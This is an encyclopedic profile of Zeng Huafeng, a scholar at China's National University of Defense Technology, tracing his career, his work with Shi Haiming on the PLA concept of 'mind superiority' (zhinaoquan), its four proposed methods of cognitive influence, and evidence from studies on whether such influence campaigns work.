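# Zeng Huafeng, scholar of war and technology at China's National University of Defense Technology

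## Who is Zeng Huafeng, and where has he worked?

Zeng Huafeng (曾华锋) is a Chinese military academic who writes about how science and technology change war. He has worked at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), an engineering university in Changsha that belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. In 2014 he and a colleague, Shi Haiming, published a book arguing that future wars will depend on control over how people think. The book made their term for that control, *zhinaoquan* (制脑权, "mind superiority"), common in Chinese military writing, which is the main reason people outside China read him.

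The American analyst Beauchamp-Mustafaga called Zeng a "leading PLA theorist" in *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), an article on Chinese influence operations for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. This was a judgement of Zeng's writing, not a PLA title, and the only jobs on record for Zeng are academic. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also credited Zeng and Shi with being the first in the PLA to show a wide audience that the internet could sway a whole nation's opinion. A brief from IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, credits Zeng with coining the term "national cognitive security" in 2013.

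### A career known from a few dates

The best evidence for Zeng's position is a Japanese source, Tsuchiya (2015), *ニューロ・セキュリティ* ("Neuro Security"), which identifies him as professor and dean of NUDT's College of Humanities and Social Sciences when the book came out in January 2014. Shi was then a lecturer at an NUDT research centre on defence technology and social development. No other dated source for the deanship turned up, and Tsuchiya does not say when Zeng took or left the post.

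Zeng and Shi had already published a book on technology and war in 2007, according to Tsuchiya. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's notes list articles by the pair from 2011 and 2013, the later one in a journal on the PLA's political work. So Zeng had been writing on the subject for about seven years before the book that made his name, but the titles do not show what post he held in those years. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also places him at NUDT when citing an article that Zeng and Zhu Xueling wrote for *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, on 17 October 2017. This is the latest dated affiliation found, but it does not show whether he was still a dean, and no source found puts him in a named post after January 2014.

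A short search found no date or place of birth for Zeng, no degree or field of training, no post before the deanship, no rank, and nothing on whether he has retired. Tsuchiya says the concept came from PLA *kanbu* (幹部), a Japanese word that can mean officers or senior staff, without specifying which. The missing facts are not necessarily secret. Chinese books and journals often print a note on the author, and the notes in Zeng's own publications may well include several of them.

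Zeng is also easy to confuse with NUDT engineers who work on brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. Part of the confusion comes from the term *zhinaoquan*. Beauchamp-Mustafaga points out that it can also be translated as "brain control", a phrase the PLA uses for such things as steering machines by thought. The person most likely to be mistaken for Zeng is Hu Dewen. A speaker's biography from ICGNC, a conference on guidance, navigation and control, describes Hu as a professor in NUDT's College of Intelligent Science who studies brain signals and "brain–computer collaborative control". Zeng belongs to a different college and writes about such technology as a scholar of war. No source found shows him working on it in a laboratory.

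### A humanities college among engineers

Zeng's college was unusual within the National University of Defense Technology, a very technical institution. The university traces its history to a military engineering academy that the PLA founded in Harbin in 1953. The academy moved south to Changsha in 1970 and took its present name in 1978. The university advertises its TianHe supercomputers, one of which topped the world ranking in November 2010, and its work on the BeiDou satellite navigation system and magnetic levitation trains. Its president, Lei Yongjun, is an engineer and major general who has spent his career on structural mechanics and solid rocket motors, according to China Youth Daily's *国防科技大学校长调整* (2026), a notice on the change of president that June.

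The university has both a president and a political commissar, the officer responsible for the party's authority in a PLA unit. Jiang (2026), in *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance*, names Zhang Zhan as commissar and reports on an article in which Zhang called for breakthroughs in core technologies so that China could "fundamentally reverse dependence on others". A humanities scholar at an engineering university likewise has good reason to write about weapons.

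A humanities college at NUDT exists partly to teach. Chinese universities require their students to take courses in political theory, and at technical universities a humanities college commonly teaches them, often together with the philosophy of science and technology. A military university has a further reason to teach such courses, since its graduates become officers in the Communist Party's army. In 1999 NUDT also absorbed a military political academy in Changsha and two other local military colleges, but it is unclear from the sources found whether Zeng's college grew out of the political academy.

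The other part is research on how new technology affects war and soldiers. The name of Shi's research centre referred to that connection, and the 2007 book is part of the same research. The college also covered other subjects. *Jianquan Feng*, an undated profile page from Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, lists another member of NUDT's School of Humanities and Social Sciences, whose field is intelligence and national security. The sources found do not name the senior scholars who built up the study of technology and war at NUDT before Zeng.

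Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes about a decade of NUDT research on subliminal messages, which are images or sounds too brief or faint for a person to notice. Some of it looked at how such messages might lower Chinese soldiers' resistance to political indoctrination, and researchers tried a few of the methods on NUDT students during a class. He does not say which college ran the work or name Zeng among the researchers, but he notes that Zeng and Shi, in their 2014 book, treat subliminal messaging as a key technology for influencing how an adversary thinks. The experiments on students show that people at the university also treated the political education of their own side as a problem for applied psychology.

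In 2017 the Central Military Commission, the party's top military body, rebuilt the university. It combined the old NUDT with four other PLA institutions: the University of International Relations, the National Defense Information Institute, the Xi'an Communication Institute and the College of Electronic Engineering. It also added a college of meteorology and oceanography from another PLA university, and a research institute that, according to China Youth Daily, had belonged to the commission's equipment department. The new university answers directly to the commission.

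It is less clear what became of Zeng's college. The rebuilt university has a College of Liberal Arts and Sciences and a College of International Studies, but no College of Humanities and Social Sciences. The College of Liberal Arts and Sciences may have taken in Zeng's staff, but no source found confirms this. Work on the subject continued at the university. Its event listings include a symposium on "cognitive approaches to war literature" in November 2021 and, the next month, the sixth in a series of international seminars on national security strategy and the development of science and technology. Neither listing mentions Zeng.

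### The party's army and political work

Zeng's interest in minds is easier to understand in light of the army he worked for. The PLA is the Communist Party's army, and the party guards that arrangement closely. An analysis from the Hoover Institution quotes a *PLA Daily* article of December 2006: "The party's banner is the armed forces' banner." In 2017 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a party congress that he wanted an army that "obeys the commands from the party" and can win battles, in that order, as Mulvenon (2022) recounted in testimony to a US congressional commission.

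What the PLA calls political work is meant to keep the army under the party's control. Commissars and political departments teach doctrine, monitor morale and loyalty, and try to keep out ideas that might weaken that control, such as the idea that the army should belong to the state instead of the party. Tsuchiya reports that in April 2014, three months after Zeng and Shi's book appeared, a *PLA Daily* article warned that messaging apps such as WeChat would spread this idea among soldiers. The worry has lasted, and Wang, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, describes a senior political officer in the PLA's air force complaining that "hostile forces" were spreading misguided ideas in the ranks and calling for "absolute loyalty" to the party.

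Political work also has an outward-facing side, best known for the "three warfares". Psychological warfare aims to break an opponent's will or confuse its judgement, public opinion warfare uses the media to win support at home and abroad, and legal warfare uses law to justify China's actions and constrain an opponent's. The three first appeared in Article 17 of the PLA's 2003 regulations on political work. Foreign writers usually treat them as tools for use against other countries, but Tsuchiya argues that the PLA originally used them mainly within its own ranks and on the Chinese public. He likewise sees Zeng and Shi's theory as methods of domestic political work applied to foreigners. If he is right, that helps explain why the theory came from a humanities college in a party's army.

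### Informatized warfare

Chinese military writers also describe war as moving through stages, from mechanized warfare, fought with engines and armour, to "informatized" warfare, in which information networks connect forces and the side that handles information better has the advantage. This was official policy well before Zeng's book. Tsuchiya quotes the party congress report of November 2012, in which Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, said the army must be able to win local wars "under informatized conditions". According to Mulvenon, Xi's 2017 targets were to largely complete mechanization and make major progress on informatization by 2020, and to modernize the armed forces by 2035.

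Informatized warfare was largely a matter for computer engineers at NUDT, but Zeng and Shi used a broader meaning of "information". In a March 2014 interview that Tsuchiya summarizes, they said that information has a physical form and a mental one, and that the mental form travels through language, culture and the media. By that definition, films and news broadcasts are part of informatized war, as data links are, and people trained in the humanities can contribute to the subject.

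According to War on the Rocks, an American defence commentary site, Chinese leaders have stressed "intelligentized" warfare since 2022, with artificial intelligence at the centre of military modernization. Zeng's best-known work predates this change in official vocabulary, and most of its examples involve television, film and the internet.

### What an article in *PLA Daily* counts for

Much of what foreigners know of Zeng's thinking comes from *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, which published articles by him and interviewed him. Some of what the paper prints is official policy, but it also publishes signed articles in which officers and scholars try out ideas. The "Military Forum" page in PLA Daily (2020) for 7 May has a heading that translates as "contending views". An article on that page lists the dangers of using artificial intelligence in war, including an arms race in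 which no great power dares fall behind and machines that speed up decisions until striking first looks attractive. The article is evidence of what the paper's editors thought fit to discuss, not of a PLA decision to go slow on artificial intelligence.

The PLA's 2003 political work regulations are official doctrine and bind the whole force. Below them are textbooks such as the *Science of Military Strategy*, which China's National Defense University issued in 2015 and which foreign analysts treat as a guide to how the PLA teaches its officers. A signed newspaper article by an NUDT dean ranks lower than either, however often others cite it. NUDT is also an unlikely source of doctrine, because strategy and doctrine have traditionally been the responsibility of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, according to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the U.S. National Defense University.

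IDSA writes that the Academy of Military Science published the 2014 book and that the book was about the PLA's strategy for cognitive warfare. Because the academy writes doctrine, this makes two academics' argument sound like an official plan. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also names the academy's press as the publisher, but Tsuchiya's bibliography lists the PLA Press. Whichever is right, the authors worked at NUDT, and a book does not become doctrine because of who published it. In 2015, Tsuchiya judged that mind superiority was still only a proposal.

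## What did Zeng and Shi Haiming write together?

Zeng developed the idea of mind superiority with Shi Haiming (石海明), a junior colleague at NUDT whom Tsuchiya lists as a lecturer in 2014. In *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023) calls both men professors. Shi may have been promoted by then, or Beauchamp-Mustafaga may be using the word loosely.

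None of the sources found explain how Zeng and Shi divided the work. Shi's name comes first on their 2011 article, and Zeng's on the 2013 article and the 2014 book. In Chinese journals the first author has usually done most of the work, so Shi may have written much of the 2011 article. Accounts in English sometimes leave Shi out. For example, the Indian institute IDSA credits Zeng with the term "national cognitive security", which he and Shi introduced together.

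### The 2007 book and the case against physical war

The first book Tsuchiya credits to the pair appeared in 2007, under a title that translates as *From Physical War to Psychological War*. No other mention of it was found, and Tsuchiya gives no publisher and does not list it in his bibliography. He describes it while summarizing an interview that Zeng and Shi gave in March 2014, so his account may reflect how they described the book seven years later, when they had a new theory to promote. They may also have had co-authors whom he does not name.

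Zeng and Shi used "physical war" to mean war as armies fight it today, with weapons based mainly on physics. They complained that its targets change too easily, that the strategic space for it is limited, and that its cost has soared. Tsuchiya does not expand on the first complaint. The second seems to be about nuclear weapons. The purpose of war, they said, is to destroy the enemy and preserve oneself, a formula familiar from Mao Zedong's military writings. Nuclear weapons make it hard to do both, because a country that uses them to destroy its enemy may be destroyed in return.

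To support the third complaint, they said that killing one enemy soldier cost about $3,000 in Napoleon's time and $6 million in the Gulf War of 1991. They concluded that armies had to find a way out of the physical model of war.

The figures are weak support for that conclusion. Tsuchiya gives no source or method for them. Inflation does not explain the gap, since American prices rose only about tenfold between the two wars, while the cost per death supposedly rose two-thousandfold. The bigger problem is that the number of dead is uncertain. The Gulf War cost the United States and its allies about $61 billion, so $6 million per death implies roughly 10,000 Iraqi soldiers killed. Estimates range from a few thousand to 100,000, and at the top of that range the cost per death falls to about $600,000.

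Cost per enemy killed is also a strange way to judge a war. The coalition's aim in 1991 was to get the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and it spent heavily on aircraft and guided weapons partly to keep its own losses low. A quick war with few deaths looks very expensive by this measure, and the bloodless victory that Zeng and Shi hoped for would look infinitely expensive because no enemy would be killed.

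The war in Ukraine since 2022 is even harder to fit into their argument. It became a war of attrition, with each side trying to wear down the other's troops and equipment. Small drones costing a few hundred dollars killed soldiers and wrecked armoured vehicles, which shows that killing can get cheaper as well as more expensive. The nuclear argument holds up better, since Russia's arsenal helped to keep NATO troops out of the fighting, though it did not prevent a very large conventional war. Zeng and Shi could fairly reply that Ukraine's survival has depended on its people's will to fight and on public support abroad. That makes opinion important alongside physical force, which is a more modest claim than theirs.

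Their second argument drew on how the United States fought. In the high-technology wars since 1991, they said, political and psychological aims had become clearer and commanders had worked under tight limits. They pointed out that the American military held more than 70 press conferences during the Gulf War and showed film of guided bombs hitting buildings. In the Iraq War, it displayed its strength before the invasion and then fired more than 300 cruise missiles, which threw Iraq's forces into confusion and weakened their will to resist. These examples show commanders thinking about an audience, but the psychological effect depended on the use of real bombs and missiles.

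Others in the PLA also thought that physical weapons were nearing their limits. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a 2013 textbook on information operations, edited by Ye Zheng, argued that weapons such as precision-guided missiles could improve little further and that future progress would have to come from information. If Tsuchiya's account of the 2007 book is right, Zeng and Shi had reached a similar position six years earlier, though they looked to psychology for further progress.

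### Images, brains and national security

In July 2011 Shi and Zeng published "The Communication of Military Technology: Visual Image, Cognition and War" in the social science journal of Changsha University of Science and Technology. Judging by the title, they had moved from studying what weapons do to studying what people think when they see them. According to Tsuchiya's summary of the March 2014 interview, they said that displays of American weapons, together with war films, had persuaded viewers that the American military was invincible.

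In a 2012 article, Zeng and Shi, possibly with others, referred to *Mind Wars* (2006), a book by Jonathan Moreno, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Moreno examined how American security agencies were trying to use research on the brain and nervous system, including drugs, brain imaging and devices that link brains to machines. Tsuchiya concludes that the book strongly influenced the theory of mind superiority.

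Zeng and Shi cited Moreno's book, but its influence on them was probably narrower than Tsuchiya suggests. They had argued for psychological war in 2007, on grounds of cost and nuclear danger, and by 2011 they were writing about images. Moreno wrote about laboratories, whereas most of their examples come from politics and the media. His influence is easier to see in their interest in brain-computer interfaces. In the March 2014 interview, they said the American military was stepping up its research in this field.

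Their most important article before the book was "On National Cognitive Space Security Strategy", a nine-page paper in the May 2013 issue of *Theoretical Studies on PLA Political Work*. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who shortens their term to "national cognitive security", says they first used the term in 2011 and set out the full concept in the 2013 article. IDSA's date of 2013 for the term is therefore about two years late.

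"Cognitive space" is Zeng's name for the area of feelings, perceptions, beliefs and values in which people reason and decide. Calling it national and a matter of security implies that the state should guard it, as it guards its airspace. In the March 2014 interview, Zeng and Shi said this was harder than guarding territory. A government can tell when a foreign ship or aircraft has entered its waters or airspace, but cognitive space has no visible border. They also said the struggle over it has no clear end. The Korean and Vietnam wars stopped at some point, but a contest between ideologies can go on for decades without a shot being fired.

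The purpose was defensive. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA writing on the cognitive domain from 2005 had mostly concerned how commanders make decisions in wartime, and the internet played little part in it. He dates a second phase to 2013–2016, when the PLA's main worry was that the United States would use the internet, and later social media, to undermine Communist Party rule. The 2009 protests in Iran had first alerted the PLA to social media. In his later report, he adds the unrest in the Middle East and the "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that brought down governments in several former Soviet republics. Chinese officials saw American involvement in all of these. Zeng and Shi applied the idea of the cognitive domain to a whole population, whereas earlier authors had mostly applied it to military commanders.

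The measures they recommended in the March 2014 interview were mostly defensive too. They wanted China to take part in managing the security of the global internet, to back a new Chinese body for network security, and to make its own culture more creative. (They called the body the "Network Space Security Committee". Tsuchiya could find nothing with that name and thinks they meant the party's leading group on cybersecurity.)

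The trouble is that Zeng and Shi defined threats very broadly. They said that Western countries were spreading democratic and liberal values in China through visitor programmes, Fulbright exchanges and the foundations that help Chinese students go abroad. Many Chinese scholars and students had competed for those places. If cognitive space has no border, and an academic exchange can be part of an attack on it, officials have no obvious way to tell a foreign operation from a citizen who has simply come to disagree with the party. In Tsuchiya's summary of the interview, Zeng and Shi don't address this problem.

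### The 2014 book and its publicity

The January 2014 book is titled *制脑权: 全球媒体时代的战争法则与国家安全战略*. Beauchamp-Mustafaga first translated the main title as *Mind Superiority*, then changed it to *Command of the Mind* in 2023. The subtitle translates as "The Laws of War and National Security Strategy in an Age of Global Media". Zheng Youlin's book from 2000 has the same main title, but Tsuchiya says Zheng used the term for control of financial markets.

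PLA Press (解放军出版社) is the more likely of the two publishers named for the book. Beauchamp-Mustafaga named the Academy of Military Science's press in 2019, but in 2023 he named PLA Press in both his text and his bibliography. Tsuchiya's entry also names PLA Press, though it omits the word "media" from the subtitle. No library catalogue entry turned up that would settle the question, so the book's copyright page remains the best check.

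Zeng and Shi publicized the book energetically, as the four known pieces from the months around its release show:

| Date | Outlet | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2013 | *PLA Daily* | Article by Zeng and Shi, "Seize 'Mind Superiority' in Future Wars" |
| 19 February 2014 | *PLA Daily* | Article by Zeng and Shi, "Pay Attention to the Contest for 'Mind Superiority'" |
| 27 March 2014 | People's Daily Online | Interview with Zeng and Shi |
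| 16 June 2014 | *PLA Daily* | Interview with Zeng by Huang Kunlun |

The June interview and the December article have almost the same headline and are easy to confuse. The March interview appeared on the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, so it reached readers outside the military. According to Tsuchiya, Zeng and Shi wrote in the February article that people associate the word "film" with Hollywood, "basketball" with the NBA, and an American soldier with *Saving Private Ryan*.

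Four pieces in six months show that military and party editors thought the subject worth covering. Zeng and Shi wrote or gave all four themselves, so the pieces don't show what other Chinese scholars thought of the book. No sales figures or reviews from the time turned up.

The publicity did much to shape how foreigners understood the theory. Tsuchiya based his summary mainly on the March interview, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga took his 2019 list of Zeng's methods from the June interview. Interviews tend to leave out qualifications and references that a book has room for. In 2023 Beauchamp-Mustafaga quoted the book itself, including its opening pages, and concluded that it had helped to popularize the idea of the cognitive domain. He also thought that Zeng had borrowed the concept from Lu Jixuan, a PLA researcher in Nanjing who published a book on the subject in 2012.

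### Work with others

The latest publication by Zeng found for this report is the *PLA Daily* article of 17 October 2017, written with Zhu Xueling. Its title translates roughly as "Mind Superiority Operations: A New Model of Competition in Future Wars". Zhu is listed first, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga credited only Zeng in the text of his 2019 article and named Zhu in a note.

Zhu's earlier work suggests what the new co-author may have contributed. In 2013 a Zhu Xueling, presumably the same person, published an article with two colleagues in the journal *National Defense Technology* on how the brain responds to emotional faces shown too briefly to be noticed. The same issue carried other articles on subliminal perception, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes as a long-running interest at NUDT. In the 2017 article Zhu and Zeng linked the new form of war directly to advances in brain science, whereas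 the subtitle of the 2014 book had tied it to global media. Zhu's background may explain some of that change, though Zeng and Shi had been interested in brain research since at least 2012.

Shi did not co-write the 2017 article, and the sources found do not cover Shi's work without Zeng. Anything Shi published separately, on artificial intelligence or another subject, is evidence of Shi's views, not Zeng's.

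## What is mind superiority, and how did Zeng think it is won?

Mind superiority is the ability to dominate an opponent's thinking and decisions, ideally so completely that the opponent gives in without a battle. The Chinese term, *zhinaoquan* (制脑权), combines the characters for control, brain and power. It is modeled on the Chinese terms for command of the sea and command of the air, and Tsuchiya reports that Zeng and Shi's book ranked mind superiority with these. Tsuchiya takes it to mean that a country is stronger than its enemy in cognitive space and can act there without serious interference. The comparison with air power is loose, because an air force can test its command of the air by flying and counting its losses, and nobody has an equally plain test for command of minds.

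### Mind superiority and brain control

The middle character means the brain as a physical organ, but most of Zeng's examples concern opinions and beliefs, so translations differ. Kania (2020) uses "mental/cognitive dominance" in *Minds at War*, and Tsuchiya uses "brain supremacy". Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks "command of cognition" (制认知权) would fit PLA theory better, and some PLA authors have begun to use that term instead.

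The translation of *zhinaoquan* (mind superiority) can change what a reader thinks the PLA is doing. In 2020 Guo Yunfei, the president of a PLA university, wrote in *PLA Daily* that *zhinaoquan* would become the key to operations in the cognitive domain. Chinascope, a site that translates Chinese sources, published what appears to be the same article with the term translated as "brain control". In its introduction, the site wrote that the PLA "had already started research on human brain control". Guo did expect brain science to matter in war, but he was urging competition for mind superiority, not reporting experiments.

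"Brain control" is a better translation of a different term, *naokong* (脑控), which according to Kania mainly refers to brain-computer interfaces. Reversing the two characters gives *kongnao* (控脑), controlling someone else's brain, which she lists as a separate aim. PLA authors do not always distinguish the terms. Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes a 2020 *PLA Daily* article that used "brain-controlled warfare" to cover cultural influence, guidance of public opinion and biological weapons together, and he thinks its author confused the usual categories.

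### Three spaces of war

In the March 2014 interview that Tsuchiya summarizes, Zeng and Shi said that informatized war takes place in three spaces: natural space (land, sea, air and outer space), technical space (the internet) and cognitive space (people's minds and spirits). To lead a future war, they said, a country must hold "discourse power" (话语权), roughly the power to set the terms in which others discuss events. They considered the highest form of informatized war to be winning in cognitive space without sending soldiers to fight, an ideal they took from ancient Chinese strategists.

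In their book, Zeng and Shi called cognitive space "a brand-new battlefield", but also said that psychological warfare had always taken place there. By Beauchamp-Mustafaga's account of the book, only the major militaries' attention to it was new. Zeng and Shi counted American ideas such as public diplomacy and strategic communication, and Russian ones such as media warfare, as part of this contest.

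Zeng defined cognitive space most fully in his 2017 article with Zhu Xueling, which also lists its "intangible factors": leadership, morale, cohesion, training, experience, situational awareness and public opinion.

That list seems to be American in origin, because a 2006 US military manual, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes for another purpose, gives the same seven factors in the same order, with a couple of others in between. Most of the seven describe troops and their commanders. Only public opinion clearly refers to civilians, the main subject of Zeng's theory, so the list fits the older, battlefield idea of the cognitive domain better than his own.

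Zeng and Shi described conflict in cognitive space as having no borders, having no clear end, and being open to manipulation. By selecting information and building up an image, the media can affect people who are hardly paying attention. The internet makes the lack of borders worse because a government can't easily control what circulates there or tell whether it is harmful.

### Four methods

Zeng and Shi named four ways to win mind superiority. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists them from Zeng's June 2014 interview, and the examples come from Tsuchiya's summary of the March interview.

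Manipulating perception means influencing what people think in order to control what they do. Zeng and Shi said it could work on one person, a group or a whole country. They drew on six tools listed by the American futurist Alvin Toffler: accusing the enemy of atrocities, exaggerating the stakes, demonizing the enemy, insisting that anyone who is not a supporter is an opponent, claiming God's approval, and discrediting the other side's propaganda.

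Their example was Ukraine, where protests had brought down President Viktor Yanukovych a month before the interview. They said Western countries had manipulated Ukrainians' perceptions from the first street demonstrations, using the internet, the media and politicians' statements to attack the government's mistakes and a measure that strengthened the president's powers. They considered this a very important reason the crisis ended in violence and a change of government. They did not mention Russia in this account, which had annexed Crimea nine days before the interview.

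The method Beauchamp-Mustafaga translates as "cutting off historical memory" targets a nation's sense of its past. Zeng and Shi said that people who lose that sense stop feeling that the country is their spiritual home and become open to wrong ideas. They complained that Chinese television dramas set during the war with Japan gave resistance fighters superhuman powers for entertainment and profit, when the real fighters were ordinary people who suffered terribly.

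The dramas are a strange example of warfare because they involved no enemy. Chinese companies made them for Chinese viewers, under Chinese censorship. Zeng and Shi may be right that the dramas cheapened the war, but that is a failure of taste or regulation. Calling it a battle for mind superiority stretches the idea to cover almost any bad history.

Zeng and Shi argued that changing how a country thinks depends on its elites, because the public follows their values. They compared the process to putting a "virus program" into an influential person, after which the public may accept conclusions that have little to do with the facts. They blamed the Soviet collapse on this process. In the last years of the Cold War, they said, the West won over Soviet economists, who filled the media with arguments for a market economy until the Soviet people gave up their own social system and culture.

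Attacking symbols means mocking or discrediting the things that hold a nation together, such as heroes, monuments, anniversaries and even clothes. Zeng and Shi mentioned the Mao-style suit that Xi Jinping wore on a visit to France. They argued that a nation gradually loses its identity if people reverse right and wrong and ridicule great figures. They approved of China's recent decision to create a memorial day for the Nanjing massacre. The party clearly shared their worry, since China passed a law in 2018 to protect the reputation of "heroes and martyrs", but no source found links the law to Zeng.

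### A warning about China's own weakness

Two of these examples are about Western powers bringing down governments, and two are mostly about what Chinese people should remember and respect. None shows China influencing another country. The rest of the March interview is similar. Zeng and Shi said that the United States was using economic globalization to turn its culture into the world's culture.

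Zeng and Shi were just as worried about the internet, where they said China had no leading role and the United States had a monopoly on advanced technology. They mentioned Washington's recent announcement that it would give up some of its control, apparently meaning its oversight of internet domain names, but did not expect American management of the internet to change soon. The US government ended that oversight in October 2016, though American companies kept most of their influence over what people see online.

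The 2017 article reads more like a plan than a description of a threat. Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes it on using "popular spiritual and cultural products as weapons" to change other people's values and social systems, with targets ranging from individuals to "people around the world". Zhu and Zeng also wrote that brain science would bring "new opportunities" for psychological operations.

But the article doesn't make clear who would use these weapons. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, it drew on American psychological operations against the Soviet Union. One passage he translates in his later report says that control of cognitive space would make a country abandon "its own exploration" of its social system and development path. Chinese officials use much the same words for what they think the West wants to do to China. Zhu and Zeng were probably describing a method that any major power could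 use, including their own. That goes further than the 2014 interviews, but it is not evidence of a Chinese operation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledges that Zeng may have been "somewhat bombastic".

### Did the methods cause what Zeng said they caused?

Zeng's most important case is the Soviet collapse. The 2014 book, in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's translation, describes it as the result of a "quiet war" that the United States had "carefully planned, arranged, and launched". Western governments did try to influence Soviet opinion, through means including radio broadcasts and cultural exchanges, and many Soviet economists came to favour markets. But those economists could see shortages and weak growth for themselves, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 cost the state much of its export income. Gorbachev's reforms then loosened the party's control while nationalist movements grew in the republics.

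The speed of the Soviet collapse is also hard to reconcile with slow ideological poisoning. In March 1991, about 70% of voters in Soviet Ukraine supported keeping a reformed union. In August, hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow and failed. In December, more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence.

China is an awkward case for the theory too. Its leaders invited Western economists to advise them in the 1980s and formally adopted a "socialist market economy" in 1992, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. So listening to foreign economists and accepting markets can't be enough to bring down a communist state.

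In Ukraine, the protests began in November 2013 after Yanukovych's government, under heavy Russian pressure, suddenly declined to sign an agreement with the European Union. They grew after police beat students, and again after parliament restricted protest. Then dozens of people were shot dead in central Kyiv. American and European politicians openly encouraged the protesters, and Western money had supported Ukrainian civic groups for years, so Zeng and Shi were right that the West was involved. But by their own account, the West took advantage of the government's own mistakes.

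There is good evidence that foreign media affected Ukrainian voters in 2014, although the media were Russian. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas compared places in Ukraine that could receive Russian television with places that could not. Reception raised the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The effect was largest among people who already leaned towards Russia, and the broadcasts seem to have put off some who strongly favoured the West. They deepened an existing division more than they gave anyone control over what Ukrainians thought.

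Studies of influence campaigns elsewhere have found very different results. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and checked which posts from Russian accounts had probably reached them. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

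A more encouraging result for Zeng comes from Daniel Mattingly and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*. In their experiment with about 6,000 people in 19 countries, 54% of those who watched real videos from Chinese state media preferred China's political model to the American one, against 16% of the comparison group. This is a very large effect, but the researchers measured it soon after participants watched videos that most of them would never have chosen. The videos also praised China's growth and stability, which is ordinary advertising for a country and has little to do with severing historical memory or mocking national symbols.

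Zeng's best reply would be that such studies are too short. He and Shi said the contest lasts for decades, and a survey during one election could easily miss a slow change in what people consider normal. Comparing individuals also can't reveal an influence that has reached everybody, as Hollywood more or less has. And if the targets are a few hundred economists or officials, researchers will learn very little from a survey of ordinary voters.

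This is a reasonable reply, and at least one study has looked at people exposed to foreign media for years. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but those around Dresden could not get the signal. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this difference and survey data from the late 1980s. They found that West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life under communism, probably because it entertained them. One case can't settle the matter, but it shows that long exposure to an opponent's culture need not weaken a government. The reply also makes Zeng's theory hard to test, because if mind superiority takes decades to work and has no visible effect until a state collapses, almost any collapse can count as proof of it.

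Zhu and Zeng came close to admitting the difficulty in their 2017 article. In the passage Beauchamp-Mustafaga translates, they divided psychological operations into producing information, sending it, and influencing someone with it, and called the last part "the most uncontrolled link". They hoped brain science would help.

### What Zeng wrote about technology

In the March 2014 interview, Zeng and Shi said that an army without a scientific and technological advantage could hardly win a modern war. Their best-known illustration was the 2009 film *Avatar*, in which a soldier uses a brain-computer interface to operate a distant body. They said the film helped people imagine a war in which brains and computers exchange information and people control machines from far away. This is closer to *naokong* than to mind superiority, because the soldier is controlling a body and nobody is changing what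 he believes. Zeng and Shi also cited a remark by a senior Pentagon official as evidence of American progress in the field, but Tsuchiya could not trace it.

They also pointed to research combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information science and cognitive science, along with polymer technology. They said these advances were already reaching into the human brain. They also wanted the PLA to study the technology that gives information its power to influence people, which they thought most people overlooked. They did not explain in detail how any of this would help carry out the four methods. Brain science is more prominent in the 2017 article, but the passages available in translation mention no specific device or experiment.

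Zeng has also written about biology. Kania cites him for the view that biotechnology could support "biological deterrence", including the possibility of genetic weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. She calls such discussions in PLA writing troubling but ambiguous, and her short reference doesn't make clear whether Zeng was recommending these weapons or warning about them. Landoni's *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* (2026) treats cognitive and biological warfare together as parts of PLA thinking, but Zeng's four methods all work through what people watch, read and remember.

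No text by Zeng found for this report discusses artificial intelligence (AI). The link between AI and these ideas comes from other writers. Tsuchiya grouped AI with the brain as a new strategic area in 2015, and IDSA mentions China's spending on AI just before introducing Zeng's work. Chinese military authors such as Guo began to tie AI to mind superiority around 2020. Zeng may still have mentioned AI, since foreign readers know the 2014 book and the 2017 article mainly through short quotations.

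## How have others used and judged his ideas?

Tsuchiya traces the word *zhinaoquan* to Zheng Youlin's finance book of 2000, which predates Zeng and Shi's theory, though no source found connects the two uses. The military ideas Zeng and Shi attached to the word also had an earlier history, much of it American.

### Where the ideas came from

In July 2001 the US Department of Defense sent Congress a report on "network centric warfare", in which scattered forces share information over computer networks and act together. Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits this report with introducing the "cognitive domain", alongside the physical and information domains. A 2006 US manual described how forces might operate in the cognitive domain, using psychological operations to influence an adversary's thinking and military deception to mislead the adversary.

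Chinese officers read this material closely. Many early PLA writings on the subject seem to draw on a single 2005 Chinese book about American operational theory. In 2006, the PLA textbook *Science of Campaigns* mentioned the cognitive domain once.

PLA authors were already writing about operations in the cognitive domain in 2005, and Shi and Zeng published on cognition and war in 2011. These dates cast doubt on Beauchamp-Mustafaga's later claim that Lu Jixuan coined the concept in 2012 and that Zeng borrowed it. The title of Lu's book does include "cognitive domain operations", the phrase that PLA authors came to prefer, so Lu may deserve credit for the first full book on the subject. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga had not had access to the book when he wrote his 2019 article, and he noted then that PLA authors cited it less often than Zeng and Shi's.

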